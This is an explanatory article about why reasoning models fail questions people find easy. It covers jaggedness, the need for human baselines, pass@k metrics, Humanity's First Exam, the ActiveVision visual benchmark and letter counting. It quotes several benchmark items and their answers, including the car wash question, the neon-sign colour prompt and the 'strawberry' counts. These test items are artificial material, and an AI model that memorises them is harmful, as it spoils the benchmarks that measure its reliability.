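# Reasoning model failures on problems humans find trivial

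## What are reasoning models, and when is a problem trivial for humans?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, was the first widely known example. AI systems have since produced formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) notes that leading models still occasionally fail at tasks that people find elementary. What such a failure means depends on which model produced it and whether people really find the task easy.

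Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which are often pieces of words and not single letters. They produce one token at a time. An ordinary language model usually starts on its answer straight away, while a reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, which can run from a few lines to many pages. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model can write a subtotal early in the trace and use it later. Ordinary models can also write out steps if a user asks, but developers have trained reasoning models to do it by default and to do it well.

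That training is mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as sums with known results or code that must pass certain tests. The model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make traces like those that ended in a correct answer more likely. *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reports that reasoning training improved capability so much per dollar that companies gave it computing power they had meant for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Models stayed about the same size in 2025, while their reinforcement learning runs grew much longer.

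Karpathy's review also describes a new control that came with this training, the thinking length (the number of tokens in the trace), which developers offer to users as an effort setting. Readers therefore can't tell from a model's name alone whether it reasoned. For example, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared "thinking" with "non-thinking" models in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the non-thinking group because they ran it with its thinking tokens switched off.

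Researchers call the mixture of impressive and poor performance jaggedness. The phrase "jagged frontier" goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper on management consultants by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. The paper describes AI as doing some tasks easily while failing at others that seem about as difficult. Karpathy used the term "jagged intelligence" in a post of 25 July 2024, reproduced in O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), and gave the example of a model that could not tell which of 9.11 and 9.9 is bigger.

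Jaggedness is judged against human abilities, which are also uneven. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and jagged to the extent that they depart from it. They also propose a numerical index of jaggedness. By this definition a pocket calculator is extremely jagged, but this isn't a problem because people know what it is for. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that the practical problem is that users cannot tell in advance which of their questions fall into a weak spot.

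Gans compares a model's uneven reliability to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is not. The average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average length of the span they are standing on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the long spans stand for regions where a model is unreliable, users encounter more unreliability than an average over spans would suggest. This argument is theoretical, and it assumes that users' questions are spread evenly across the range of tasks.

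### Trivial, tedious and trick questions

Writing about AI failures on "easy" questions tends to group problems together even when humans do much better on some than on others. A trivial problem is one that nearly all adults solve quickly and without special knowledge. For example, Kelly and colleagues show a picture of coffee mugs and ask how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

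A tedious problem has many steps, all of them easy. Malek and colleagues gave models a paragraph and a list of six words, and asked how often each word occurred. With paragraphs of at least 50 words, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 found the right counts at least once in five attempts on 95% of the problems. With paragraphs of at least 150 words, that fell to 35%. Each group had only 20 problems, so the exact figures are rough, but the drop is large. The individual steps were no harder in the longer paragraphs. If a step goes wrong 1% of the time, a hundred steps in a row all go right only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), whether a person or a model does them. Failure on a tedious problem is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the underlying skill, and we can't assume that people would be perfectly accurate either.

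A trick question has a short solution, but its wording pulls many people towards a wrong answer. In one that circulated widely in early 2026, a person wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and must decide whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of the models answered "walk". Wunderlich calls the question trivial, but only 71.5% of the 10,000 people surveyed by Rapidata chose "drive", so it fits this definition of a trick question.

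Some researchers now write such questions on purpose. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes test items that each contain one absurd action inside an otherwise ordinary request for help. An automatic checker screens the items for whether they read like a real user's request, and one of its five scores rates how well the story hides the trap. A question that looks natural may therefore still be one that many people would get wrong.

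### What a human baseline needs

The only way to find out whether a problem is trivial for humans is to test people on it, and the result depends on how the test is run. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, reviewed published comparisons between people and machines and found that several left out how many people took part, how they were recruited, or how much their scores varied. One claim of better-than-human image classification rested on a single human annotator. Cowley and colleagues recommend giving people and machines the same or closely matched items, running a pilot to check that participants understand the instructions, paying participants fairly, including attention checks, and keeping members of the research team out of the sample. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in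 AI companies' model reports, calls for similar details and, where there is no human baseline, an explanation of why not.

A small sample is weak evidence that nearly everybody can answer a question correctly. If ten randomly chosen adults all get it right, the share of adults who would fail could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a hundred adults all get it right, that upper bound drops to 3%.

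Time and instructions also matter, and they make the car wash survey hard to interpret despite its huge sample. Wunderlich describes the participants as people "given two buttons and no time to think", whereas the models had to write out their reasoning as well as choose an answer. Some of the 28.5% who chose "walk" may have tapped at random. If every attentive person had answered correctly and everyone else had tapped at random, the random tappers would have made up 57% of the sample. That seems too many, so a fair number of people probably did fall for the wording, but the survey cannot distinguish them from the careless.

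Paying people for correct answers can reduce carelessness, though the effect may be modest. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering questions alone and with a chatbot, the researchers added a bonus of $0.10 per correct answer to a base payment of $5. Mean accuracy on mathematics questions was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, an improvement the researchers described as small. Two thirds of the comparisons involved people working with a chatbot, so they provide less evidence about unaided humans than the total suggests.

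Many test designers skip all of this and assume that people would succeed. Recruiting a sample takes time and money, which feels wasteful when the answer looks obvious. Kelly and colleagues, for instance, selected their starting prompts partly by a review tag for being easily human-solvable, which is a judgement rather than a measurement of human performance. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) found that a surprising number of tests of "human-like" AI contain no human data. They gave samples from nine existing benchmarks to 117 people, whose answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average, and 45% of the time on a benchmark about supportive language.

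Most of those nine benchmarks cover subjects like irony, morality and dark humour, where people can reject the official answer without being wrong, so the 69.7% figure does not apply to counting mugs. It is still a reason to be less trusting of a test author's sense of what is obvious. The assumption that humans would succeed is probably safe for the mugs, but it would have been wrong for the car wash.

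### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

Most people hear about these failures through a screenshot or a pasted chat, which often leaves out the model and its settings. A post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), shows how much can hang on that. The problem was to find all digits A to E, with A not zero, for which ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320, where ABCDE stands for a five-digit number and so on. One solution is 20078, since 20078 + 78 + 78 + 78 + 8 = 20320. The blogger found seven solutions by hand. ChatGPT missed some of them, and the blogger asked how that could happen when AI was reportedly solving competition problems that are far harder. (The problem is tedious more than trivial: the sum simplifies to 10000A + 2000B + 300C + 40D + 5E, and the rest is checking cases without losing any.)

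The first commenter asked which model the blogger had used, because GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning mode, had solved the problem correctly. The blogger had used the free version of ChatGPT. When asked in February, that version gave its name as GPT-5.2, but the original exchange was months old, and the blogger suspected that it came from GPT-5.1. A colleague with a paid account got all seven solutions from a program that ChatGPT wrote to try every combination. The colleague reported that ChatGPT also did fine when told to solve the problem by logic. Another commenter compared the non-reasoning versions to a person who has to answer immediately on gut feeling. It remained unclear at the end of the thread whether any reasoning model had failed.

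The later successes are also hard to interpret. By then the problem had been on LinkedIn for three months, and one reply suggested that someone might have posted a solution that ended up in the AI's data. Running a program is also different from reasoning through the cases. Morris and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it, which includes its tools and interface, and a pasted chat often does not show which of the two produced the answer.

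Voice modes add to the confusion. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker GPT-4o-era model, though many people would assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay about the car wash question, mentions a YouTuber who demonstrated the failure in a mobile app's voice mode, which viewers could easily have mistaken for the state of the art.

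Even when the mode is known, a single answer is weak evidence of how often a model fails. Wunderlich asked each of the 53 models the car wash question once and then ten more times. Eleven were right the first time, and only five of these were right in all ten repeats. Sonar, a Perplexity model, was right the first time and wrong in all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and right in six of the ten. Wunderlich left every model on its default settings, so the test does not show what more reasoning would have done. Single examples that people share are even weaker evidence, because people are more likely to post failures than correct answers. If a model fails a question 1% of the time and a thousand people try it, about ten of them will see a failure they could post.

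Researchers use different measures for what a model can do and what it does every time. The usual one, pass@1, is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt. pass@k is the share it answers correctly at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it answers correctly in all k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k because one success in several tries is not good enough for such agents.

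If a model always gets one of a test's two questions right and gets the other right half the time, its pass@1 is 75%. Over four attempts, it has about a 94% chance of getting the harder question right at least once (1 − 0.5⁴), so its pass@4 is about 97%. It has only about a 6% chance of getting that question right all four times (0.5⁴), so its pass^4 is about 53%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that one has to calculate pass^k for each question before taking the average. Raising the overall 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, which is much too low here.

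Researchers estimate a model's true success rate from repeated runs. If a model succeeds in c of n runs on a question, the *τ-bench* estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to pick k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven of Wunderlich's ten repeats. That gives a pass^4 of 35/210, or about 17%, and a pass@4 of 100%, because any four of the ten runs include at least one success. Neither measure can be calculated this way from a single run when k is above 1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only pass@1, too often from one run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

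## How often do the best models of late 2026 still fail easy questions?

The five best models of November 2026 fail 2% to 4% of single attempts at easy questions chosen because models sometimes get them wrong. This figure comes from Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that Kelly and colleagues released on 24 November 2026 with results for 18 models. The test's main score is far stricter than single-attempt accuracy and is easy to misread.

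### How Google DeepMind wrote the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from posts on X and Reddit in which people showed elementary mistakes by newly released models. The posts covered five broad areas: logic, visual perception, arithmetic and counting, following constraints, and questions with a false premise. They assembled 500 trial prompts from posts like these, public lists of failures and elementary-level exams. Many of the prompts mixed several skills, so the researchers divided the material into 23 narrower abilities, such as identifying colours or manipulating symbols by a rule while ignoring what the symbols mean.

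They then wrote new questions, called seeds, for each ability. Each seed had to target only one ability and pass a review for simplicity (the task and the mistake are easy to explain), relatability (people can solve it with common sense or by looking) and "shock value" (a failure by a leading model looks absurd). Finally, at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for this test in May and June 2026. This left 321 seeds.

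The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, and covers 20 of the 23 abilities. Each family contains a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Constraint satisfaction, which includes obeying instructions that go against what a model would naturally write, has 13 families, while general arithmetic has three and analogies have none.

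One of the published prompts shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order, separated by semicolons. The correct answer is "green; yellow; white; blue; blue". Kelly and colleagues class this as colour identification, but answering also requires finding the third letter of each word and keeping the words in order. A model could therefore get the answer wrong without misjudging a colour, and probably no question about a busy picture can isolate one skill completely.

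Google DeepMind has published only 112 of the prompts. It keeps the other 432 private so that developers are less likely to train on them or tune models to them (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### Sixteen correct answers

Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search, code or a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's question). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best pass@1, at 97.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 97.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 96.8%. The top five models scored between 96% and 98%.

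All five also scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough, this is a very weak test, because a model could fail one of the four prompts every time and still score 100%.

The main score, family pass^4, requires success "across both repeated runs and closely related variants", as Kelly and colleagues put it. Faisal explains that a model has to answer each of the four prompts correctly four times, for a total of sixteen correct answers. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), a Swedish report that draws on the news site The Decoder, also refers to sixteen correct answers in a row. The score's name is therefore misleading, because the 4 suggests four attempts.

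Astra also led on this measure, with 92.4%. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and the lowest of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. With only 136 families, a score like Astra's has a margin of error of roughly four or five percentage points. Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is probably real, but smaller gaps near the top may be due to chance.

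The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of families. For example, 92.4% of 136 is 125.7. The likely reason is that the researchers had six attempts at each prompt and needed only four, so they could average over the possible choices of four, as the *τ-bench* formula does. With that formula, a model whose only mistake in a family is one wrong answer in six tries at one prompt gets a third of the credit for that family, because four attempts drawn from those six will miss the wrong one a third of the time.

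In a later article, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) wrote that the best model still fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions. But one in thirteen is the approximate share of question families in which Astra gets at least one of sixteen attempts wrong. It gets about one in 45 individual attempts wrong.

### Errors pile up in a few families

If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 61% chance of getting sixteen attempts in a row right (0.97¹⁶). Family pass^4 covers sixteen attempts, and the top five models scored 85.8% on it, far higher than independent errors would predict. Comparing that score with 89%, the chance of getting four attempts in a row right (0.97⁴), would wrongly suggest that the errors were close to random slips.

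If Astra's errors were independent, it would get all sixteen right 70% of the time at its own error rate, but it scored 92.4%. The rest of the top five also scored higher than independent errors would predict, whatever their exact pass@1. Their pass@1 is at most 98%, which would give a score of only 72% if errors were independent, and the lowest of the five scored 80.5%.

Astra gets 2.2% of attempts wrong, and these errors are concentrated in a small share of the families. At least 7.6% of families must contain errors, because Astra lost that much credit. Its average error rate within the families where it makes mistakes is therefore at most 29% (2.2 divided by 7.6). It may fail one of the four prompts nearly every time, or each of them about a quarter of the time. The family score doesn't show whether Astra is unable to handle one variation or is unreliable on the whole type of question.

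Some clustering of errors is expected because some questions are harder than others, but it matters for how people use these models. Rojas warns in the first article that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound across steps. If the errors cluster, many chains of easy steps will succeed much more often than that warning suggests, and some will fail much more often because they include a step that the model often gets wrong.

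Developers who automate one easy step and repeat it thousands of times can test that step first. If it has an error rate of 25%, ten trial runs have a 94% chance of turning up at least one mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot a different question every day can't test this way and, as Gans describes, has no way of knowing in advance which questions it is likely to get wrong.

### The effect of choosing questions that models fail

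None of these scores measures how often models fail easy questions in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if a panel model had failed it, which raises the error rate by an unknown and possibly very large amount.

The panel made twenty attempts at each candidate, four by each of five models. If every model fails a question at the same rate p, the chance of at least one failure in twenty attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. A question that models fail 10% of the time has an 88% chance of getting through. At a failure rate of 1% the chance is 18%, and at 0.1% it is 2%.

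An example with invented numbers shows how much this can distort an average. Suppose that, out of 1,000 easy questions, models fail 990 just 0.1% of the time and the other ten 30% of the time. The average error rate is 0.4%. After the panel screens the questions, about 20 of the 990 remain, along with all ten that models often fail. The average error rate on these 30 questions is about 10%, which is 25 times as high, though the models are the same.

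The real effect on the top scores is probably smaller than in this example. The top-ranked models are newer than those on the panel and may no longer share all of the panel's weaknesses. Some seeds will also have got through because one model happened to answer wrong once. Many of the failures may have come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and Astra may still answer those questions correctly.

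The filter could also affect the ranking. Two of the panel models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. A question that troubles only Claude models therefore had eight chances to get into the exam, compared with four for a question that troubles only OpenAI's models. If newer models inherit their predecessors' weak spots, the exam contains relatively few questions that OpenAI's models find hard. This might explain a little of OpenAI's lead, although the amount can't be determined from the published scores. The same bias would work against Google's models, even though Google wrote the exam.

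At the start, the panel removed questions that every model always got right, because they can't be used to tell models apart. The researchers also wanted to measure how often models slip on simple work. Most benchmarks measure whether a model can solve a hard problem once, or once in several tries, and a model can score well on them despite frequent slips. Kelly and colleagues argue that inconsistent models leave people unsure where they can safely use them, and that critical or automated work requires high confidence in every answer. They excluded tools and multi-step tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it.

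The exam works well as a stress test. It can show that a model still has weak spots on simple tasks and whether the next model has fewer on the same questions. To estimate everyday error rates, researchers would need a random sample of the easy questions people actually ask, including the vast majority that no model gets wrong.

Future editions of the exam may be even more selective. Google DeepMind is running a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, until 15 December 2026. It offers $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise to people who submit everyday questions that current models still fail. Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later editions. If scores then drop, it may be because the questions got harder.

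### People make mistakes on the exam too

Four independent raters tried the seeds, and Faisal reports that at least three of the four answered every seed in the final exam correctly. On average, the raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt, which is lower than Astra's 97.8% and the pass@1 of every model in the top five.

If the 90.8% covers only the seeds in the final exam, about 37% of those seeds must have had one wrong answer, since each had either three or four correct answers out of four. Some of those mistakes were probably careless, and others may have come from unclear questions. Either way, a question that one rater in four gets wrong may not be trivial for people.

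The comparison between raters and models is also loose. The human figure covers only the seeds, while the models' scores include the three variations in each family. The raters' average comes from single attempts, so there is no human score comparable to Astra's 92.4%. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get sixteen answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes probably cluster too, which would raise that number, but people also get bored, which would lower it.

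The exam is therefore strong evidence that the best models sometimes fail simple questions, but much weaker evidence that they fail them more often than people do. The evidence for that gap comes mostly from tests that use images.

### Most of the errors are visual

Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. In 31% of the wrong answers, models misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in another 23% they miscounted distinct objects.

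The make-up of the exam explains part of this. It has 316 prompts with images and 228 with text only, so the prompts with images would account for 58% of the errors even if they were no harder. If every perceptual error came from a prompt with an image, those prompts produced wrong answers at about twice the rate of the text prompts or more, though the text prompts still accounted for a good share of the errors.

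Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Techkoll, again citing The Decoder, reports that more computing time does not solve the problem. One plausible reason is that a model can check a sum or reread a rule while reasoning, but if it has misread the picture, further reasoning may just build on the mistake.

### ActiveVision

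*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) describes a second test, designed to measure this weakness directly. It starts from the observation that people's eyes keep moving around a picture, guided by what they have found so far. Current models instead convert an image into a fixed series of tokens once, at the start. They can still shift their attention among those tokens while they reason, so Zhang and colleagues treated it as an open question whether models go back to the picture in any useful way.

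The ActiveVision benchmark has 17 tasks of three kinds. Some involve scanning a whole scene, such as counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Others involve following a path, such as tracing a rope through its crossings and listing the labels along the way. The rest involve comparing fine details, such as counting the pieces of fabric whose outline exactly matches a template.

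To make an ActiveVision item, a program draws a layout with random positions, shapes and curves, which also fixes the right answer. An image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic picture. The irregular layouts are meant to defeat any model that describes the picture once and then reasons from the description. Twenty scattered dots, for example, have 190 pairwise relations, far too many to describe in a sentence or two. Zhang and colleagues drew five items per task from these programs, 85 in total, without selecting for items that models had failed. But they chose the tasks to target a suspected weakness, so ActiveVision isn't a random sample of visual questions.

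The table shows how many of the 85 items each model solved at its highest effort setting. The last column gives the scores of three models that Zhang and colleagues also ran as coding agents, which could write and run their own image-analysis programs.

| | Without tools | As a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 (10.6%) | 32 (37.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 (8.2%) | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 (5.9%) | – |
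| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 (4.7%) | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 (3.5%) | 43 (50.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 (2.4%) | 21 (24.7%) |
| Three people (average) | 81.7 (96.1%) | – |

With 85 items, the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5's score is roughly 6% to 19%, so the order of the models means little. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be chance. The high human scores also suggest that the answers stayed correct when the image generator redrew the layouts.

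Three people are too few to show that nearly all adults could do these tasks. The participants took 34 seconds per item on average, and some of the tasks are more tedious than trivial. The scoring gives no partial credit, so missing a single shape makes a count wrong. But the participants were scored the same way, and each got between 94.1% and 97.6%.

The tasks that were hardest for the models were not the ones that were hardest for people. On the five path-following tasks, the three participants made no mistakes, while the six models together got 5 answers right out of 150. People scored lowest, at 80%, on counting shapes that appear only once in a picture. GPT-5.5's best result, three out of five, was on matching dot patterns, which was also one of the harder tasks for people. Five items per task is a very small sample, but the contrast on the path-following tasks is hard to dismiss.

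These scores seem to conflict with the 96% to 98% that the leaders achieved on Humanity's First Exam, but both the questions and the models were different. Over 40% of the prompts in Humanity's First Exam have no image, while Zhang and colleagues built their pictures specifically to be hard to put into words. The 10.6% result comes from the models of mid-2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, which are newer than the six in the table, may do much better on ActiveVision.

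### What more reasoning changed

Zhang and colleagues ran several models at every effort setting. When GPT-5.5 went from no reasoning to its highest setting, its cost per item rose nearly a hundredfold and its accuracy rose from 2.4% (two items) to 10.6% (nine items). Claude Fable 5's accuracy did not improve when its cost per item rose 31-fold.

As a check, the researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the questions without the pictures, and it scored 2.4%. With reasoning switched off, the model did no better than this when it had the pictures. Reasoning helped it use the images, but only a little.

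When models got the counting tasks wrong, they counted too few objects, and they missed a larger share as the picture became more crowded. In three of the path-following tasks, they usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, and no model completed a single path exactly in any of the 18 runs that Zhang and colleagues pooled. This suggests that the length of the tasks is not the only problem, because models that made only occasional slips would get further before going wrong and would sometimes reach the end.

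On two of the comparison tasks, GPT-5.5 without reasoning missed 73% of the real differences between two panels and reported false differences in 21% of the identical places. At medium reasoning effort and above, it missed every real difference and reported no false ones, because it answered "none" almost every time. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model falling back on a safe answer when it can't make out the details.

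### Tools help with some of it

Code made a large difference, as the table shows, but it helped more on some tasks than others. The three agents solved 43% to 66% of the comparison items, where a program can cut out the template and measure it against each candidate. On the path-following tasks, the agent running Fable 5 solved 10 of 25 items, the Opus 4.8 agent solved 3 and the GPT-5.5 agent solved 1. None of them solved any item that required counting tangled loops. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per item and used $2.74 to $7.63 worth of computing.

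Zhang and colleagues found that some of the agents' programs failed on realistic textures and counted the cracks between cobblestones as part of the figure they were meant to analyse. The agents often did not notice such errors. In one maze, a program written by Claude classified a shadowed stretch of hedge as open path, and so found a route between two entrances that are not connected. The program drew this route over the picture, where a person could have spotted the error at a glance. Claude looked at the same picture, judged that the route never crossed a hedge, and gave the wrong answer.

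## Can reasoning models count the letters in a word?

Reasoning models in 2026 almost always count the letters in a single word correctly if they reason before answering. Some of them get certain words wrong every time when reasoning is switched off. The best-known test question is "How many r's are in strawberry?", which many 2024 models answered "two". Researchers still disagree about why it is so hard for models to count letters without reasoning first.

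### What a model receives when someone types "strawberry"

Before a language model processes any text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains chooses tokens by how often they occur in text. Common strings of letters get their own token, while rare words are split into several. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows how GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry". With nothing in front of it, the word becomes "str", "aw" and "berry". Adding capitals, a leading space or a bracket changes the tokens. The paper lists 16 variants that use 22 different tokens in total, and a model has to learn that all 16 spell the same word.

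The model receives each token as an ID number and looks up the corresponding vector (a long list of numbers). The ID number for "berry" doesn't show that the word contains two r's. The model can learn this only from its training text, such as passages that spell words out.

Tokens make a word's letters harder for models to access, but models still learn a lot about them. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested 16 models that anyone can download, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They fed in sentences that mentioned a word without asking anything about it, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's internal state. In all 16 models, the probe identified the word's first letter, last letter and most frequent letter better than cruder clues such as the word's length would allow. About 70% of this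 information was already in the tokens' vectors before the network had processed them.

To answer the strawberry question directly, a model has to retrieve that "str" has one r, "aw" none and "berry" two, and add these up, all within the calculation that produces the next token. The wrong answer "two" would fit a model that counts the double r in "berry" as one, but also a model that outputs a small number without counting.

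A reasoning trace lets a model count letters step by step instead of all at once. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model first writes the word as s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y, with separators that keep each letter in its own token. It then goes down the list and keeps a running total, writing 1 after the first r, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Each step depends only on the next letter and the previous total, which are both already in the text. The model still has to recall the spelling to write out the letters.

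A model can go wrong at each step of spelling out a word and counting its letters. If it recalls the "berry" in "strawberry" as b, e, r, y, it will find only two r's even if it counts carefully. If it writes "rr" without a separator, the pair may be a single token, and the model may count it once. A model can also list the letters correctly in its trace and then give the wrong final count. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) report such traces in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, which is why they marked only the final answers.

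### Single words in 2026

In a study of how web shop design influences AI shopping agents, Halimeh and colleagues used letter counting to check that the reasoning setting made a difference. They asked six models five questions, each 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with reasoning on high. Two questions were about "raspberry", and three were about made-up words whose letter counts no model could have memorised. Overall accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with reasoning on high.

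| | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Answers that spelled the word out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The reasoning setting didn't help the Claude models, because they usually spelled the word out in the answer itself. The OpenAI models almost never did this and instead replied in one short sentence. Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini more than any other model. Switching reasoning off therefore doesn't stop every model from working step by step, so a comparison of "reasoning" with "non-reasoning" settings can mean different things for different companies' models.

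The errors were concentrated in particular words. GPT-5.4 miscounted the three w's in "waspbewwy" in all 100 attempts without reasoning, but counted them correctly in all 100 with reasoning. Even without reasoning, it counted the five b's in "baspbebbby" correctly in 90 of 100 attempts, so not all made-up words were a problem.

With reasoning on high, 20 of 3,000 answers were wrong, all from GPT-5.4-mini. Nineteen were for "waspbewwy" and one was for "baspbebbby", made-up words in which the counted letter appears two or three times in a row. The model made no mistakes counting the r's in "raspberry", which also has a double letter but is a real word whose spelling it could have learned. GPT-5.4-mini also spelled the word out less often than any other model, in 77% of its traces.

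Five questions are a narrow test, even when repeated many times. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues took only a few attempts to find misspelled or made-up words whose letters ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini miscounted, although they published screenshots rather than error rates. They also present evidence that developers have trained recent models on the strawberry question. A model that has learned "three" as the answer may repeat it for a misspelling with an extra r, much as models tested by Malek and colleagues made mistakes on slightly altered versions of famous puzzles. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and probably do at least as well on single words.

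Reports of letter-counting failures continued in 2026. On 3 June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above search results, kept finding p's in the word "Google". The article attributes this to Gemini, but an AI Overview doesn't show which Gemini model wrote it or how much that model reasoned. Search summaries have to be fast and cheap, so the model was plausibly a small one that did little or no reasoning.

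Even that may not fully explain the mistake about "Google". When Halimeh and colleagues asked for the number of w's in "raspberry", all six models, including the small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, correctly answered zero every time, with and without reasoning. The mistake may have come from an older model, or from web pages that the summary drew on. Yank-Jacobs also mentions asking ChatGPT for the n's in the days of the week (there are three), but one exchange doesn't show how often a reasoning model would fail.

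### Why the direct answer is hard

The usual explanation for miscounting is tokenization, which gives the model tokens instead of individual letters. Yank-Jacobs doubts this because "strawberry" is a common word, so its tokens should appear often in any model's training data. But a model can learn a token's meaning without learning its spelling, and common words tend to have the longest tokens.

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the explanation more directly. For each of 500 English words, they asked nine non-reasoning models how often a letter occurred, whether the word contained a given string, how long it was and how many different letters it had. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of the words, and the other eight models scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. Xu and Ma then replaced the normal tokenization with single-letter tokens. Accuracy stayed about the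 same or fell, though it should have jumped if the whole problem were that tokenization hides the letters.

Xu and Ma conclude that tokenization does not cause the errors. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CharBench*, object to experiments that break words up with added characters, because the result is unlike the models' training text. Xu and Ma had partly anticipated this objection by also giving models film reviews split into single characters. The models judged whether a review was positive almost as well as they did with ordinary text. They could evidently read such input, but this doesn't show that they could count the letters in it.

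The experiment shows that spelling out a word is not enough for accurate counting. When Xu and Ma prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, its accuracy approached 100% on all four tasks. The running count in a reasoning trace therefore probably matters at least as much as the spelled-out word.

Uzan and Pinter looked for the cause in the pattern of errors. They built their benchmark from 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters and tested seven models on counting and locating letters. Again, none was a reasoning model, and the models had to answer with only a number, so they could not spell the word first. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77.3% of the time (GPT-4o reached 89.5%) but located a letter's last occurrence only 32.4% of the time.

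Uzan and Pinter calculated the correlation between each feature of a word and accuracy. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. In letter counting, accuracy was barely correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average). The correlation was stronger for word length (−0.21) and strongest for the number of times the letter appeared (−0.31). Models failed more often when there was more to count, which may be because they count poorly. But a model that tends to answer "one" whatever the word would produce the same pattern, and the models did tend to give numbers that were too low.

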